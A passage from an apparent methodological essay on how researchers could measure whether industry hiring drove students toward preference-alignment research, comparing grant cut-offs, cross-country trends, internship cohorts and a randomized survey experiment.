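Only some students get internships, but practically all of them hear about well-paid jobs, so $p$ is about 1 and the formula simplifies to roughly $(R-1)/R$. If the job market made students 10% more likely to choose preference alignment, it would account for 9% of their papers on it. If it made them three times as likely, it would account for 67%. Choosing between these figures would require data on students who didn't know that companies were hiring, and in 2023 there were hardly any.

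Comparing 2023 with 2021 doesn't solve this, because ChatGPT was released in between. Comparing students who cared more about the job market with those who cared less can show whether jobs had an effect, but not how large the total effect was. Rohner and colleagues face the same limit. They can tell how much more the dependent universities reacted, but not how much self-censorship there was overall.

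### Designs that could identify a cause

Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant or internship with those who narrowly missed one would require many applicants. If 30% of 100 successful applicants later wrote a preference paper, against 20% of 100 who just missed out, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 400 people in each group, the same gap would be convincing. Microsoft's open call attracted nearly 400 proposals in total, so researchers would need to combine several programs.

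Unsuccessful applicants may also find support elsewhere. Boudou and McKeon cite earlier work in which NIH grants had only a small effect on output, apparently because rejected applicants found other funding. Similarly, if Meta rejects a student who then works on reward models at Google, comparing Meta's accepted and rejected applicants would understate how much internships matter.

Comparing countries might help isolate the effect of jobs on research topics. Suppose preference papers rose from 1% to 5% of AI papers in countries where companies were hiring heavily, and from 1% to 4% where they weren't. ChatGPT reached both groups, so it could explain the three-point rise they share, and the job market might explain the extra point. This works only if the share would have risen equally in both groups had hiring been the same. Students also emigrate, so someone in a country with no AI companies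 may be planning a career in California. It might be better to compare students in the same department who hold scholarships that oblige them to return home with those who don't.

To study internships, researchers could follow the topics the same students worked on before and after. Topics were shifting across the whole field, so some of the change would have happened without internships. To account for this, researchers could compare students who interned in 2023 with those who interned in 2024. Companies chose both groups, which removes some of the selection bias, and only the 2023 group had been inside a company during the year between. The comparison should include papers the students wrote without company co-authors after returning to university, which would also address the weakness in Yue's comparison.

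An experiment could provide the unexposed comparison group that the job market lacks. Researchers could describe several thesis topics to new doctoral students and randomly vary what they say about each topic's job prospects. If students choose preference alignment more often when told its job prospects are good, then job prospects can influence topic choice, and the size of the difference gives an estimate of $R$. However, the choices would be hypothetical, as in Myers and Tham's survey, and students would be making them several years after the surge, with a different job market in mind.
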